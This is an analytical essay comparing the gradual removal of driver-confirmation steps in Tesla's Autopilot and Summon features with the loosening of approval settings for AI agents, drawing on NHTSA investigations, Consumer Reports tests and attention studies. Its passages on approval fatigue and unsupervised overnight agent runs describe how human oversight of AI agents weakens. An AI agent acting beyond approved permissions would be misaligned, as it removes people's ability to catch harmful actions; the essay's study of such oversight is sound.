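# Driver-assistance feature creep and the expanding permissions of AI agents: a comparison

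## How a system gains the power to act without asking

Feature creep is the growth of a product's powers through small steps, each of which its maker presents as modest. Driver-assistance systems, which steer a car and control its speed while the driver supervises, have grown this way since 2016, especially Tesla's. One by one, they have dropped the requirements that the driver confirm lane changes, hold the wheel or sit in the car. The permissions of AI agents, which are language-model systems that carry out tasks using software tools, have expanded similarly since 2021. Early coding tools suggested text. Later ones ran commands with a person's approval, then without it, and some now work overnight with nobody watching.

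Whether the history of driver assistance is any guide to that of AI agents depends on what changed at each step. Describing those changes requires some terms from both fields.

### The driving levels

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. It launched the scale in 2014, according to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, describes each level in one line in *Levels of Automation*. At Level 0 the car gives warnings or brakes momentarily in an emergency. At Level 1 it continuously handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. The driver's role is the same at all three levels: "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3 the car drives, but the person must take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within a limited service area, and a Level 5 car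 needs none anywhere.

At Level 2, according to the chart in SAE Update (2022), the person in the driver's seat is driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", and must supervise constantly.

SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) adds that a level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, and describes the role the designers expect a person to play, whatever the person does. A driver who stops watching the road while using cruise control still has the role of driver. A company can therefore remove a confirmation step from a Level 2 feature, or check less often that the driver's hands are on the wheel, without changing the feature's level. Tracking feature creep within Level 2 requires a more detailed scale.

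### How an agent's action gets approved

A language model on its own only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by connecting it to a program that sends it a task and descriptions of the available tools, such as tools for reading a file, running a command or opening a web page. The model's reply may contain a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the details of its use, for instance a command to delete a folder. Nothing happens to the folder unless the program runs the call. The program may instead refuse it, or show it to a person and wait for an answer. The program then reports the outcome to the model, the model proposes the next call, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or somebody stops it.

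The permission check is in the program that surrounds the model, not in the model itself. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes the party that trains the model from the "system deployer", which builds and operates the surrounding program and routes the model's calls to tools. One company may do both. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build such programs, describes three common designs. The program can pause for approval before each consequential action, let the agent act and show the results for inspection afterwards, or let the agent run freely and halt only on a warning sign, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation. The review treats autonomy as a setting that an operator can adjust for each task and each tool.

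An agent's permission mode determines which of its actions need a person's approval. A company can loosen this setting by changing a default, without improving the model, much as a carmaker can remove a confirmation step in a software update.

### Four arrangements between person and machine

Long before either product existed, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had a scale for this. Sheridan and Verplank drew up ten levels of automation in 1978 for remotely operating undersea equipment. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000) by distinguishing stages of a task: gathering information, analyzing it, deciding and acting. The four arrangements that matter for cars and agents are in the middle of the scale, which SKYbrary, an aviation-safety library, reprints in plain words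 for air traffic controllers.

| Arrangement | Driving feature | Agent feature | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system suggests | A navigation screen recommends a lane and the driver steers into it | An email agent saves its reply as a draft | Nothing happens |
| It acts after approval | A lane change waits for the driver to use the indicator stalk | A coding agent displays a command and waits for a yes | Nothing happens |
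| It acts unless vetoed | A lane change begins by itself unless the driver cancels it | A coding agent runs its commands while a person watches, ready to press stop | The action goes ahead |
| It acts and informs | Adaptive cruise control slows for the car in front and shows that car on the dashboard | A scheduled overnight run leaves a log to read in the morning | The action has already happened |

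The email example comes from *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of automation templates on the platform n8n, which contrasts a workflow that saves a draft with one that sends the message. The study also describes "logic-gated" workflows, which don't fit in the table. In these, a software rule checks the model's output before any action is taken. Since 2026, a second model can also review the output automatically at this step.

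An arrangement applies to an action, not a whole product, so the same car can slow down without asking but wait for the driver to tap the stalk before it changes lanes. The fourth arrangement is not always the most dangerous, since few drivers would want to approve each use of the brakes. The agent entry in the third row is a loose fit because the original scale gives the person a limited time to object before the machine acts, whereas many commands finish before anyone could read them.

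Tesla moved from the second row to the third in 2019, when it let drivers switch off the confirmation for lane changes. With confirmation off, the car changes lanes unless the driver intervenes, so a driver who is looking at a phone changes lanes instead of staying in lane. The difference looks tiny on the screen, because the car proposes the same lane change and the driver can still prevent it. The supervisor now also has a deadline, since an approval prompt can wait for an answer but a veto must arrive before the action is complete.

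Suppose a system proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and its supervisor reviews 900 and catches the nine harmful ones among them. If the system needs approval to act, the 100 unreviewed proposals wait, although only one is harmful. If it can act unless vetoed, all 100 go ahead, including the harmful one. Users complain about the 99 unnecessary delays under the approval rule, and anyone selling the product has good reason to remove them.

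The calculation makes approval look better than it is because it assumes that an inattentive person stays silent, when many click yes. Approval fatigue is the habit, formed after many prompts, of approving them without reading. In the example, it lets through the same harmful action as the veto but still requires 1,000 clicks. Shavit and colleagues recognized early that a user who must approve many decisions has to make each one quickly and is less able to weigh it. They asked whether minimum review times might keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp", but left the question open.

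The veto is vulnerable to automation complacency, the decline in a supervisor's attention when a system usually works. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* describes this in drivers, who watch diligently for a fairly short time, then over-trust the automation and react more slowly when something goes wrong. In the invented example, the nine in ten would then shrink as the system improved.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* reports an experiment in which people worked with drones that identified targets, under arrangements that included advice, consent and veto. Performance, stress and workload were all significantly better under consent and veto, the two more autonomous settings, than under the two less autonomous ones. However, stress rose slightly from consent to veto, and one participant wrote, "I did not like the drone making the choices for me." The experiment supports handing work to the machine,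 but the reported contrast is between the two pairs of settings. It does not establish that moving from consent to veto, which removes the confirmation step, brought any further gain.

### Ladders borrowed from the car

Several people have already put cars and agents side by side, mostly to find words for how far the software has come. In January 2026 the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro proposed levels of AI-assisted programming modeled on the driving levels. Willison (2026), in *The Five Levels*, lists them, and there are really six, since the count starts at zero:

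- Level 0 is "spicy autocomplete".
- At Level 1 the model is an intern who writes unimportant snippets, and a person reviews everything.
- At Level 2 it is a junior partner whose every line the programmer still reads.
- At Level 3 the model writes most of the code and the human becomes a full-time reviewer.
- At Level 4 the human agrees on specifications and plans, and agents do the work. Phoenix, in *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*, describes leaving for 12 hours and coming back to check whether the tests pass.
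- Level 5 is the "dark factory", where nobody reads the code at all. Shapiro wrote that he knew a handful of people working this way, in teams of fewer than five, and Willison had talked to one such team.

Werdmuller's post *The Five Levels* quotes Shapiro as saying he borrowed the driving levels because they gave everyone a common language for where things were and where they were going. Shapiro also wrote that he had watched dozens of companies move through the tiers, but that is one observer's impression. The idea that the levels show where things are going deserves some suspicion, because SAE's own summary, *Automated Driving*, calls them descriptive and says they do not imply any order of market introduction. People read them as a sequence anyway. In Robohub's *NHTSA SAEs levels of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths*, a veteran of Google's self-driving project complained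 that the official levels began as mere ideas and went on to shape products and regulation.

The same level number can also mean different things on different scales. *Vibe Coding and Autonomous Driving* (benleane83, 2025) puts the coding assistant GitHub Copilot at Level 3 and likens it to Tesla's Autopilot because the developer must keep "hands on wheel", but Autopilot is Level 2 on the SAE scale. Shapiro's full-time reviewer likewise does the constant supervising that SAE assigns to Level 2.

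Risk managers have borrowed the idea to argue that more autonomy calls for stricter controls. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) makes this argument by tracing a line from Sheridan and Verplank through the SAE levels to levels for agents. It takes its agent levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) by Feng and colleagues, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University also published.

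Feng and colleagues define five levels of agent autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, or observer. They imagine one agent, with the same model and tools, working on the same research request at each level. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search queries and waits. When the user is an approver, it shows its plan for information only and interrupts when it needs a password or a sign-off. An observer gets an activity log and an emergency off switch. Because the agent's abilities are the same at every level, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. For example, developers can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one do simple arithmetic unsupervised.

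Developers do seem free to choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. This matters for feature creep because "the model got better" then does not by itself explain why a confirmation step disappeared. In practice, autonomy and capability are harder to separate. The test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning an autonomy level starts the agent with no help and adds user involvement until it reaches a set success rate. An agent that reaches that rate alone counts as fully autonomous, so the measurement depends heavily on the capability it was supposed to set aside. A better model also makes each confirmation prompt feel more like a waste of time.

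### Karpathy's slider

Andrej Karpathy has worked on both sides of the comparison. He led Tesla's AI work, including the neural networks for Autopilot, from 2017 until 2022, according to Electrek's *Tesla former head AI warns against believing self driving solved* (2025). In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, he described an "autonomy slider", using the example of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in language model. Depending on the task, the programmer can press one key to accept a completion, or others to let the model change a selected passage, a whole file, or the entire project.

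Karpathy said that Tesla, his old employer, had the same slider, and that over his years there "we did more and more autonomous tasks for the user".

In Cursor, the user moves the autonomy slider for each task, while at Tesla the company moved it for everyone over years. Karpathy's advice to software makers combines the two approaches. He suggests building a slider into the product for the user and thinking about how to make the product more autonomous over time, which is close to a definition of feature creep.

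He said that an AI can produce a 1,000-line change instantly, but he still has to check it, so he works in small pieces and keeps the AI "on the leash". He recalled that a faultless half-hour ride in a self-driving car in 2013 had convinced him that the technology was imminent, yet engineers were still working on it twelve years later.

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the delay between a working demonstration and a reliable product comes from a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine, and he said each further nine (99%, 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. His team at Tesla got through perhaps two or three in five years. If each step of an agent's task succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 100-step task finishes without an error only about 37% of the time.

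Patel objected that language models already have much of the general understanding that driving software had to acquire, and that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy doubted the first point but accepted the second, saying that bits are "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world. But he held that the severe consequences of failure that slowed self-driving also apply to serious software. His view of coding agents has since changed. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, by Dubach, reports that he named December 2025 as the turning point, before which the agents were helpful but needed close supervision.

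### What a good comparison would have to show

Karpathy's comparison is mainly about how long it takes to make a system reliable, and Shapiro's is about vocabulary. A comparison of how driver-assistance systems and AI agents come to act without asking needs different evidence. Matching their levels of automation is not enough, because almost any technology that improves gradually can be divided into levels.

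The comparison would have to show that similar pressures, such as complaints about prompts, a rival's launch, or the cost of a person's time, led companies to remove confirmation steps from both driver assistance and AI agents. The evidence would come from what companies and users said and did when a step was removed. If a company dropped a step after its measurements showed that the step caught nothing, that would be evidence against creep.

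For the comparison to hold, the two kinds of system would also need to affect their supervisors in similar ways, which is far from obvious. A driver may stop watching the road because there is too little to do on an empty highway, and a programmer may stop reading an agent's prompts because there are too many to answer. A remedy for one problem could easily make the other worse.

For the comparison to hold, the harms would also have to be similar in kind and result partly from removing the confirmation step. A crash that would have happened even with the confirmation in place is not evidence about feature creep. Neither is a deleted database if the user had read the command and approved it.

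## Tesla drops the confirmation and the driver's seat, 2016 to 2024

When Tesla launched Autopilot, its highway driver-assistance system, in 2015, the driver started every lane change. IndustryWeek's *Tesla Cars Can Now (Almost) Drive Themselves* describes a first version that kept the car in its lane, managed its speed and changed lanes when the driver tapped the turn signal. Tesla manuals still call this last function Auto Lane Change. The driver decides whether to change lanes and should look around before signaling, and the car does the steering. By spring 2019, Tesla had let drivers leave that decision to the car, and the system was still at Level 2.

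### A tap on the stalk

According to Autoblog (2018), Tesla introduced Navigate on Autopilot on October 26, 2018. It guides a car from a highway's on-ramp to its off-ramp and proposes lane changes, some to stay on the route and others to pass slower traffic. The driver can disable the proposals to pass or choose how readily the car makes them. On the Mild setting, the car proposes passing when traffic is holding it well below the driver's set speed, and on the "Mad Max" setting, it does so when its speed is only slightly below that.

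In the first version, the driver accepted a proposed lane change with the turn stalk. According to *Navigate on Autopilot*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual, a chime sounds if the driver doesn't respond within three seconds. If the driver ignores a lane change needed for an exit, the car misses the exit and the navigation finds another route.

In its launch post, reprinted in Electrek's *Tesla releases demo of Navigate on Autopilot with details on the rollout*, Tesla justified stalk confirmation as a safety measure that let it ensure drivers were "paying attention at the exact moment they need to". In the same post, Tesla promised that later versions would let customers waive the confirmation.

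According to Electrek, Tesla had meant the feature to make all its own lane changes but held that ability back for further validation. Elon Musk, the chief executive, said the company needed about 10 million more miles before the car could start lane changes automatically. So the confirmation was temporary from the beginning, and Tesla did not drop it just because drivers grew tired of it. The episode still fits the definition of feature creep, even though Tesla had planned the change.

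### The confirmation becomes optional

On April 3, 2019, Tesla began sending American customers the version it had promised. Tesla's *Introducing a More Seamless Navigate on Autopilot* (2019) describes three new settings:

- "Enable at Start of Every Trip" turns the feature on whenever the driver enters a route.
- "Require Lane Change Confirmation", when set to No, lets the car change lanes without waiting for the driver.
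- "Lane Change Notification" adds a chime to the visual prompt. In cars built after August 2017, the steering wheel can also vibrate.

Lane-change confirmation is on by default, according to the manual. A driver who switches it off can also turn off the alerts, which appears to leave only the visual prompt. The driver can cancel a lane change by moving the turn signal or pressing a pop-up on the touchscreen. Braking or holding the wheel in place also works, according to Consumer Reports' *Tesla’s Automatic Lane Changing Requires Significant Driver Intervention* (2019).

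As one remaining safeguard, the car would change lanes only if it detected the driver's hands on the wheel. This is weaker evidence of attention than a tap on the stalk, because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel through any number of lane changes while looking at something else. A tap confirms one proposed lane change at the time it is proposed, which was Tesla's own argument for it in October. In April the company presented the notifications as a chance to check the surroundings and cancel.

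SlashGear pointed out that a driver had to enable the automatic lane changes only once. Someone who also set the feature to start on every trip could change the settings once and never see a request again. Tesla reported nine million lane changes in 66 million miles, or about one every seven miles, so a driver would avoid some 40 taps on a 300-mile drive. The feature itself created the need for some of those taps by proposing to overtake cars that were only slightly slower, which drivers don't always need to do.

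Outside the United States, Tesla made the release depend on validation and regulatory approval. According to *Navigate on Autosteer* in Tesla's Irish manual, drivers there must still confirm each lane change.

### What half a million miles can show

Tesla based its case for the update largely on mileage. Its customers had driven more than 66 million miles with Navigate on Autopilot, and the cars had made more than 9 million suggested lane changes. Internal testers and members of its Early Access Program had driven more than half a million miles with the confirmation off. Tesla said its team reviewed the times drivers took over and found that "when used properly" the versions with and without confirmation offered "comparable levels of safety". It also said the early drivers were overwhelmingly enthusiastic and liked the feature for road trips and commutes.

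Tesla's count of 9 million lane changes doesn't measure the safety of unconfirmed ones, because drivers must have approved nearly all of them. The count leaves out proposals that drivers declined, such as when a driver saw a motorcycle coming up fast and left the stalk alone. If drivers had declined one dangerous proposal for every thousand they accepted, they would have prevented about 9,000 dangerous lane changes, and Tesla could have published the same figure. To judge how many dangerous lane changes the confirmation step prevented, an outsider would need to know how many proposals drivers declined and why.

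The half million miles are the right kind of evidence, but there are too few. Electrek's *Tesla releases new ‘more seamless’ Navigate on Autopilot feature to wider fleet* reports that early-access drivers had received the version without confirmation only the month before. People who try unreleased software probably also watch it more closely than the average owner.

Tesla's post gives no number of crashes for those miles. Suppose there were none, which is the most favorable assumption. If crashes happen independently at a true rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the crash rate is therefore:

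3 ÷ 500,000 miles = 1 crash per 167,000 miles

Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year covers that distance in about 14 years. The true crash rate might be far lower, but half a million miles without a crash could not rule out a rate that high.

The sample is far too small to compare death rates. The American fatality rate is a little over one death per 100 million vehicle miles, so ordinary driving would produce about 0.005 deaths in half a million miles. Even if the automatic version had been ten times as deadly, the trial would have had about a 95% chance of ending without a death. Tesla would have needed 300 million miles with no deaths, 600 times the trial's distance, to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no worse than one per 100 million miles. A fair comparison would use a lower rate, because the feature works on controlled-access highways, which are safer per mile than the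 average American road.

Miles may also be the wrong unit, since a car stays in its lane for most of them. If the testers' cars changed lanes as often as the customers' cars did, they made about 68,000 lane changes in half a million miles. With no crashes, the same method gives an upper bound of one crash per 23,000 lane changes. At that rate, the roughly 9 million lane changes customers had made in five months would have led to about 400 crashes.

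Tesla's safety claim also depends on the phrase "when used properly." A driver who uses the automatic version properly watches every lane change as closely as one who is about to tap the stalk, so the two versions should be about equally safe for that driver. Removing the confirmation matters most when the driver isn't watching. Separate evidence on whether drivers kept watching later led to a recall of Autopilot.

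Tesla may have had better grounds for dropping the confirmation than it published. Its takeover records could have shown that drivers almost never rejected a proposal for safety reasons, which would have been a reasonable argument for the change. But the company released only its conclusion, so the public evidence doesn't show whether the confirmation was preventing mistakes.

### Consumer Reports tries it on the road

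On May 22, 2019, seven weeks after the update, Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, published a road test that found the system far less competent than a human driver. The car cut in front of others without leaving enough space and passed in ways that several law enforcement representatives said broke state laws. The driver often had to step in. Jake Fisher, the organization's senior director of auto testing, called the system "incredibly nearsighted" and said it didn't appear to react to brake lights or turn signals.

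According to Engadget, Consumer Reports also found that the car had trouble anticipating vehicles approaching fast from behind, overtook on the right on a two-lane divided highway, and sometimes failed to return to the right-hand lane after passing. Fisher compared supervising it to "monitoring a kid behind the wheel for the very first time". Consumer Reports still thought Tesla was ahead of its rivals in autonomy, but considered it safer and more relaxing for drivers to change lanes themselves.

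This road test did not measure crash rates. The published summary doesn't give the number of lane changes or interventions, or compare the results with those from the same car with confirmation on. It does describe proposals that a sensible driver would have refused, which Tesla's figures do not. With confirmation off, the driver has to notice and stop each of these in time.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla's Autopilot Slammed by Consumer Reports* (2019) quotes Tesla as answering that drivers must remain in control at all times, "including safely executing lane changes". This correctly describes a Level 2 system, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the driver kept having to intervene. Drivers had the same responsibility as before but less time to exercise it. Tesla's manual warns that, with confirmation off, lane changes "can occur quickly and suddenly".

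David Friedman, the organization's vice president of advocacy, wanted carmakers to be required to publish validated safety evidence before selling such systems. He listed simulations, track tests and road tests with safety drivers. Tesla's half million miles covered at most part of the road tests.

### The driver gets out

In January 2016, three years before it made the lane-change confirmation optional, Tesla released Summon, which let an owner stand outside while the empty car drove itself into or out of a garage or tight parking space. In the announcement, reprinted in InsideEVs' *Tesla Model S Gets Software Update 7.1*, Tesla asked customers to become familiar with the test version on private property and said that the car would eventually drive anywhere across the country to meet its owner. Musk expected this in about two years, according to SlashGear's *With Summon, Your Tesla Gets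 A Virtual Valet*, and gave the example of an owner in Los Angeles calling a car that was in New York.

The feature Tesla delivered was far more modest. Consumer Reports tested a car that moved up to 33 feet, at around 1 mph, with its operator within 10 feet. The operator tapped once in the phone app to start the car and again to stop it, and a key fob worked in much the same way. The testers worried that an operator who dropped the fob or pressed the wrong part of it would not be able to stop the car quickly. When they closed the app on an iPhone, the car kept going. It also hit a duffel bag and a bicycle placed in its path, and one tester damaged a wheel against a curb in his garage.

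Consumer Reports asked for a dead man's switch, a control that stops a machine when the operator lets go, as on many lawnmowers. BMW's remote-parking feature in Europe already required the user to keep holding the key fob. Tesla called the concerns valid and agreed to a fix, which it sent out on February 10, 2016 (Korosec, *Tesla Adds Another Layer of Safety to Its Driverless Parking Tech*, 2016). Under the plan Tesla had described to the testers, users would have been able to start Summon only from the app and would have had to keep a finger on the screen throughout.

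The software that owners received was less strict, because they could switch off the hold-to-move button, which was on by default. Electrek's *Tesla pushes a new update with improved ‘Autopark’ and ‘Summon’ feature* attributes the option to a wish to appease owners, who tend to dislike new constraints. Switching the button off brought back the single tap and the key fob, and let a driver start the parking sequence from inside the car and then get out. Tesla's release notes described these as "more convenient ways to park" and gave the travel limit as 39 feet.

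### From the driveway to the parking lot

Smart Summon arrived in a software update that Tesla announced on September 26, 2019, in *Introducing Software Version 10.0*. The feature could drive the car through a parking lot, steering around obstacles, to reach the user or a point chosen on a map. MotorWeek's *Tesla Software Update 10.0 Includes Controversial Smart Summon Feature* quotes Tesla recommending it to customers with an overflowing shopping cart or a fussy child. Both are fair reasons to summon the car, but a parent calming a child is badly placed to supervise it while it moves.

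In September 2024 Tesla replaced Smart Summon with Actually Smart Summon. Newer Teslas lacked the ultrasonic sensors that the old version used, and InsideEVs reported that the new one navigated with cameras. The user could now also supervise through the phone, which would show a live feed from the car's cameras, according to the release notes in IoT World Today's *Tesla Rolls out Improved Self-Driving Parking Tech*.

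The table compares the three versions. It draws on Consumer Reports' description of the first at launch, Tesla's *Smart Summon* manual page for the second, and Tesla's later *Summon* page for the 2024 version.

| | Summon (2016) | Smart Summon (2019) | Actually Smart Summon (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the car does | Moves straight into or out of a space | Drives through a parking lot to the user or a chosen point | The same |
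| Farthest the user may stand | 10 feet | About 213 feet | About 279 feet |
| Farthest the car may travel in one session | 33 feet, then 39 | 475 feet | 1,558 feet |
| How the user watches | From beside the car | With a clear line of sight | With a line of sight, helped by camera views on the phone |
| Holding a button | Not required at launch, then on by default but optional | Always required | Always required |

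The travel limit may have grown less than it seems. The older manual gives 475 feet and the newer one 475 meters, which looks like a mix-up of units. But the permitted distance between user and car did grow, and the rule about watching the car became less clear. For Smart Summon, Tesla told users that they must keep the car in sight and did not need to look at the app. For the 2024 version, the manual lists a clear line of sight among the conditions for use but elsewhere only recommends it.

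Tesla tightened some safeguards while dropping others. Its *Summon*, the manual page for the original feature, says owners could turn off the requirement to hold down a button while the car moved. Smart Summon always had this requirement, and by 2024 Tesla also applied it to the simple back-and-forth version, now called Dumb Summon. The Smart Summon manual told owners not to use the feature on public roads, whereas the newer manual says the software disables Actually Smart Summon there. Tesla therefore expanded the area in which an empty car could move while tightening control over its movement.

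The button also mattered legally. KQED (2019) relayed a Los Angeles Times report that California's Department of Motor Vehicles did not consider Smart Summon "autonomous technology", because the person holding the phone was still controlling the car. Tesla likewise describes Summon as a Level 2 system, although the supervising driver may be outside the car.

### Scrapes, and the federal inquiry

Videos of trouble with Smart Summon appeared within days of its release. Firstpost (2019), carrying a Reuters report, described one of a Tesla hitting a garage wall and another of a Tesla struck by a vehicle that was backing up. Musk said owners had already used the feature more than 550,000 times, but that figure is little evidence of safety without a count of crashes or near misses. However, nobody had reported an injury, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by KQED.

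Consumer Reports also tested this version. The car stopped for no apparent reason, wandered from side to side and went the wrong way down a one-lane aisle, according to Gardner Web's *Consumer Reports Pans Tesla's Automated Valet*. The testers also found the limits on where the feature could be used confusing. CleanTechnica's *Consumer Reports Calls Tesla Smart Summon "A Science Experiment"* (2019) explains that Tesla limited it to "private" parking lots, while many people regard a shopping center's lot as public. CBS News reported that NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, gathered information about the malfunctions but did not open a formal investigation.

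On January 6, 2025, more than five years later and after the 2024 release, NHTSA opened a formal investigation covering an estimated 2.6 million vehicles (*Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions*, 2025). The agency had one complaint and at least three media reports about the new version, and 12 complaints about the old one. In several of the alleged crashes, the user had too little time to react, whether by watching the car or by releasing the button. Tesla had reported no Summon crashes under the federal order on driver-assistance crashes, but that order covers only publicly accessible roads.

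By the time the agency closed the inquiry on April 3, 2026, the count had risen to 159 incidents, including 97 crashes. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) lists Tesla's own data as the source for 142 of the incidents. None involved an injury, and almost all caused minor damage, most often to parking gates, neighboring cars and short bollards. Users had made millions of Summon journeys, and a fraction of 1% led to an incident. If the total was only two million, there was about one reported crash per 20,000 journeys, though some owners surely didn't report minor damage.

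Incidents typically happened early in a journey, when the car or the user failed to detect something close by. The app didn't give users a complete view around the car. In two crashes, snow had partly or fully covered the forward-facing cameras, and the car failed to detect the blockage and hit parked vehicles. Both users could see the obstructed view on their phones, but neither stopped the car. A dead man's switch shows that the user's thumb is on the screen, but the user may not be looking or may not understand the picture.

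Tesla sent out six software updates during the inquiry. Four dealt with blocked cameras and two with detecting gates and other objects. NHTSA then closed the case because incidents were rare and minor, but said that closing it did not rule out a safety defect.

### Why low speed made the step easier to defend

Summon moves a car with nobody in it, but it was easier to defend than lane changes without a tap on the stalk, mainly because it was slow. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a car at 65 mph has about 470 times as much as it does at 3 mph, the limit Tesla applies when a summoned car strays too far from the phone. Consumer Reports rated the risk of the original Summon as relatively low, but objected that the risk was unnecessary because a simple button could remove it.

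Even at low speed, the user doesn't always have enough time to stop the car. A car moving at 3 mph covers 4.4 feet per second, so it reaches a bollard three feet away in about 0.7 seconds. In that time the user has to see the problem and lift a thumb, and Tesla's manual warns of a further slight delay before the car stops. This fits NHTSA's finding that crashes tended to happen early, beside obstacles that were already close. Low speed mostly limits the damage, at least when the obstacle is a post. The result could be much worse with a small child behind the car, and Consumer Reports urged particular care around children and pets.

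Low speed also makes a dead man's switch practical. A car in a parking lot can usually stop safely wherever it is, so Tesla could make the car stop when the user lets go of a button. A car halfway between two highway lanes cannot stop as safely. As a result, Tesla's approval rule was stricter for the empty car than for the occupied one. The user must hold the button for as long as a summoned car moves, while a Tesla at highway speed can change lanes under a setting its driver chose months earlier.

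## What happened to drivers' attention, 2016 to 2026

Tesla's case for dropping the lane-change confirmation assumed drivers would keep watching the road. Evidence on whether they did comes mainly from crash records NHTSA examined and from a few small studies in which researchers filmed volunteers driving for a month.

### The crashes NHTSA sorted

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. In June 2022 it expanded the inquiry into an engineering analysis, EA22002, and closed it on April 25, 2024.

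The closing summary, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 crashes reported up to August 30, 2023. Investigators set 489 aside, mostly because the data were too thin, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver had time to respond to.
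- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions, such as on wet pavement.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it would have been visible for ten seconds or more. It would have been visible for less than two seconds in only eight. A car at 65 mph covers about 480 feet in five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver either never braked or braked less than a second before impact, and the same was true of steering in 78%.

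In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Tesla Model Y traveling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

These figures cover only drivers who crashed, not those who looked up from a phone and braked in time, so they can't show how often Autopilot users stop watching. They also don't include a matched group of crashes in manually driven cars, where inattention is common too. The figures are better evidence about Tesla's safeguards, because NHTSA found that these drivers crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria", which means they had passed the car's attention checks.

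The crashes after drivers accidentally switched off the automatic steering show a different problem. NHTSA studied 55 of them in detail. Typically the driver turned the wheel enough to cancel the automatic steering, while the speed control stayed on. In 43 of the 55, the crash came less than five seconds later. Autopilot resisted a driver's attempts to steer and then switched its steering off, whereas the rival systems that NHTSA tested paused lane centering and then resumed it automatically. A driver who finds that touching the wheel cancels the feature has a reason to leave the wheel alone. The slippery-road crashes are weaker evidence about attention, because the car usually left its lane almost at once and even a watchful driver might not have prevented the crash.

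NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role. It called Tesla an industry outlier for pairing a "weak driver engagement system" with "permissive operating capabilities". But weak safeguards were common. Krisher (2024) reported in *Tesla rated ‘poor’ in automated driving safety test* that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body for the insurance industry, judged only one of 14 driver-assistance systems acceptable at keeping drivers attentive.

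### A month with a system that usually works

To see how ordinary drivers change over time, IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people cars fitted with cameras. In the first study, ten volunteers spent four weeks driving a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system similar to Autopilot.

The corrected version of IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that after a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS had found errors in how its researchers coded the video, recalculated the results and withdrawn the data from a second group, who had driven Range Rovers.

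The second number seems to have the wrong baseline. The abstract of the corrected paper, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, compares hands-off driving with manual driving, not with the start of the study. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a later report by the same team, gives an odds ratio of 17.4 for that comparison and 9.55 for the change over time. With Pilot Assist on, the ten drivers had both hands off the wheel 0.5% of the time in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the last two.

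Reagan and colleagues added two more groups, for 29 drivers in all. The table shows the share of highway driving time each group spent on visual and manual distractions, such as phones, food, grooming and the car's screen.

| | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10 drivers) | Group C (9 drivers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
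| With Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| With Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

Drivers in groups A and B were at first more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but within a month their distraction had more than tripled. This looks like automation complacency, though the later figures come from about an hour of driving in group A and 36 minutes in group B, and only group B's overall increase was statistically significant.

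Group C used the system far more, and its drivers' level of distraction did not change much. From the beginning, they were distracted about a third of the time while using it, roughly twice as much as when they drove manually in the same two weeks. Perhaps they relaxed within the first few trips, too early for a two-week average to show. Unlike the earlier groups, they had been recruited for their highway mileage and drove with software that Volvo had updated twice. Their training also stressed the benefits of Pilot Assist, while the earlier groups had heard more about its limits. Reagan said the team couldn't tell whether the software explained the differences, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

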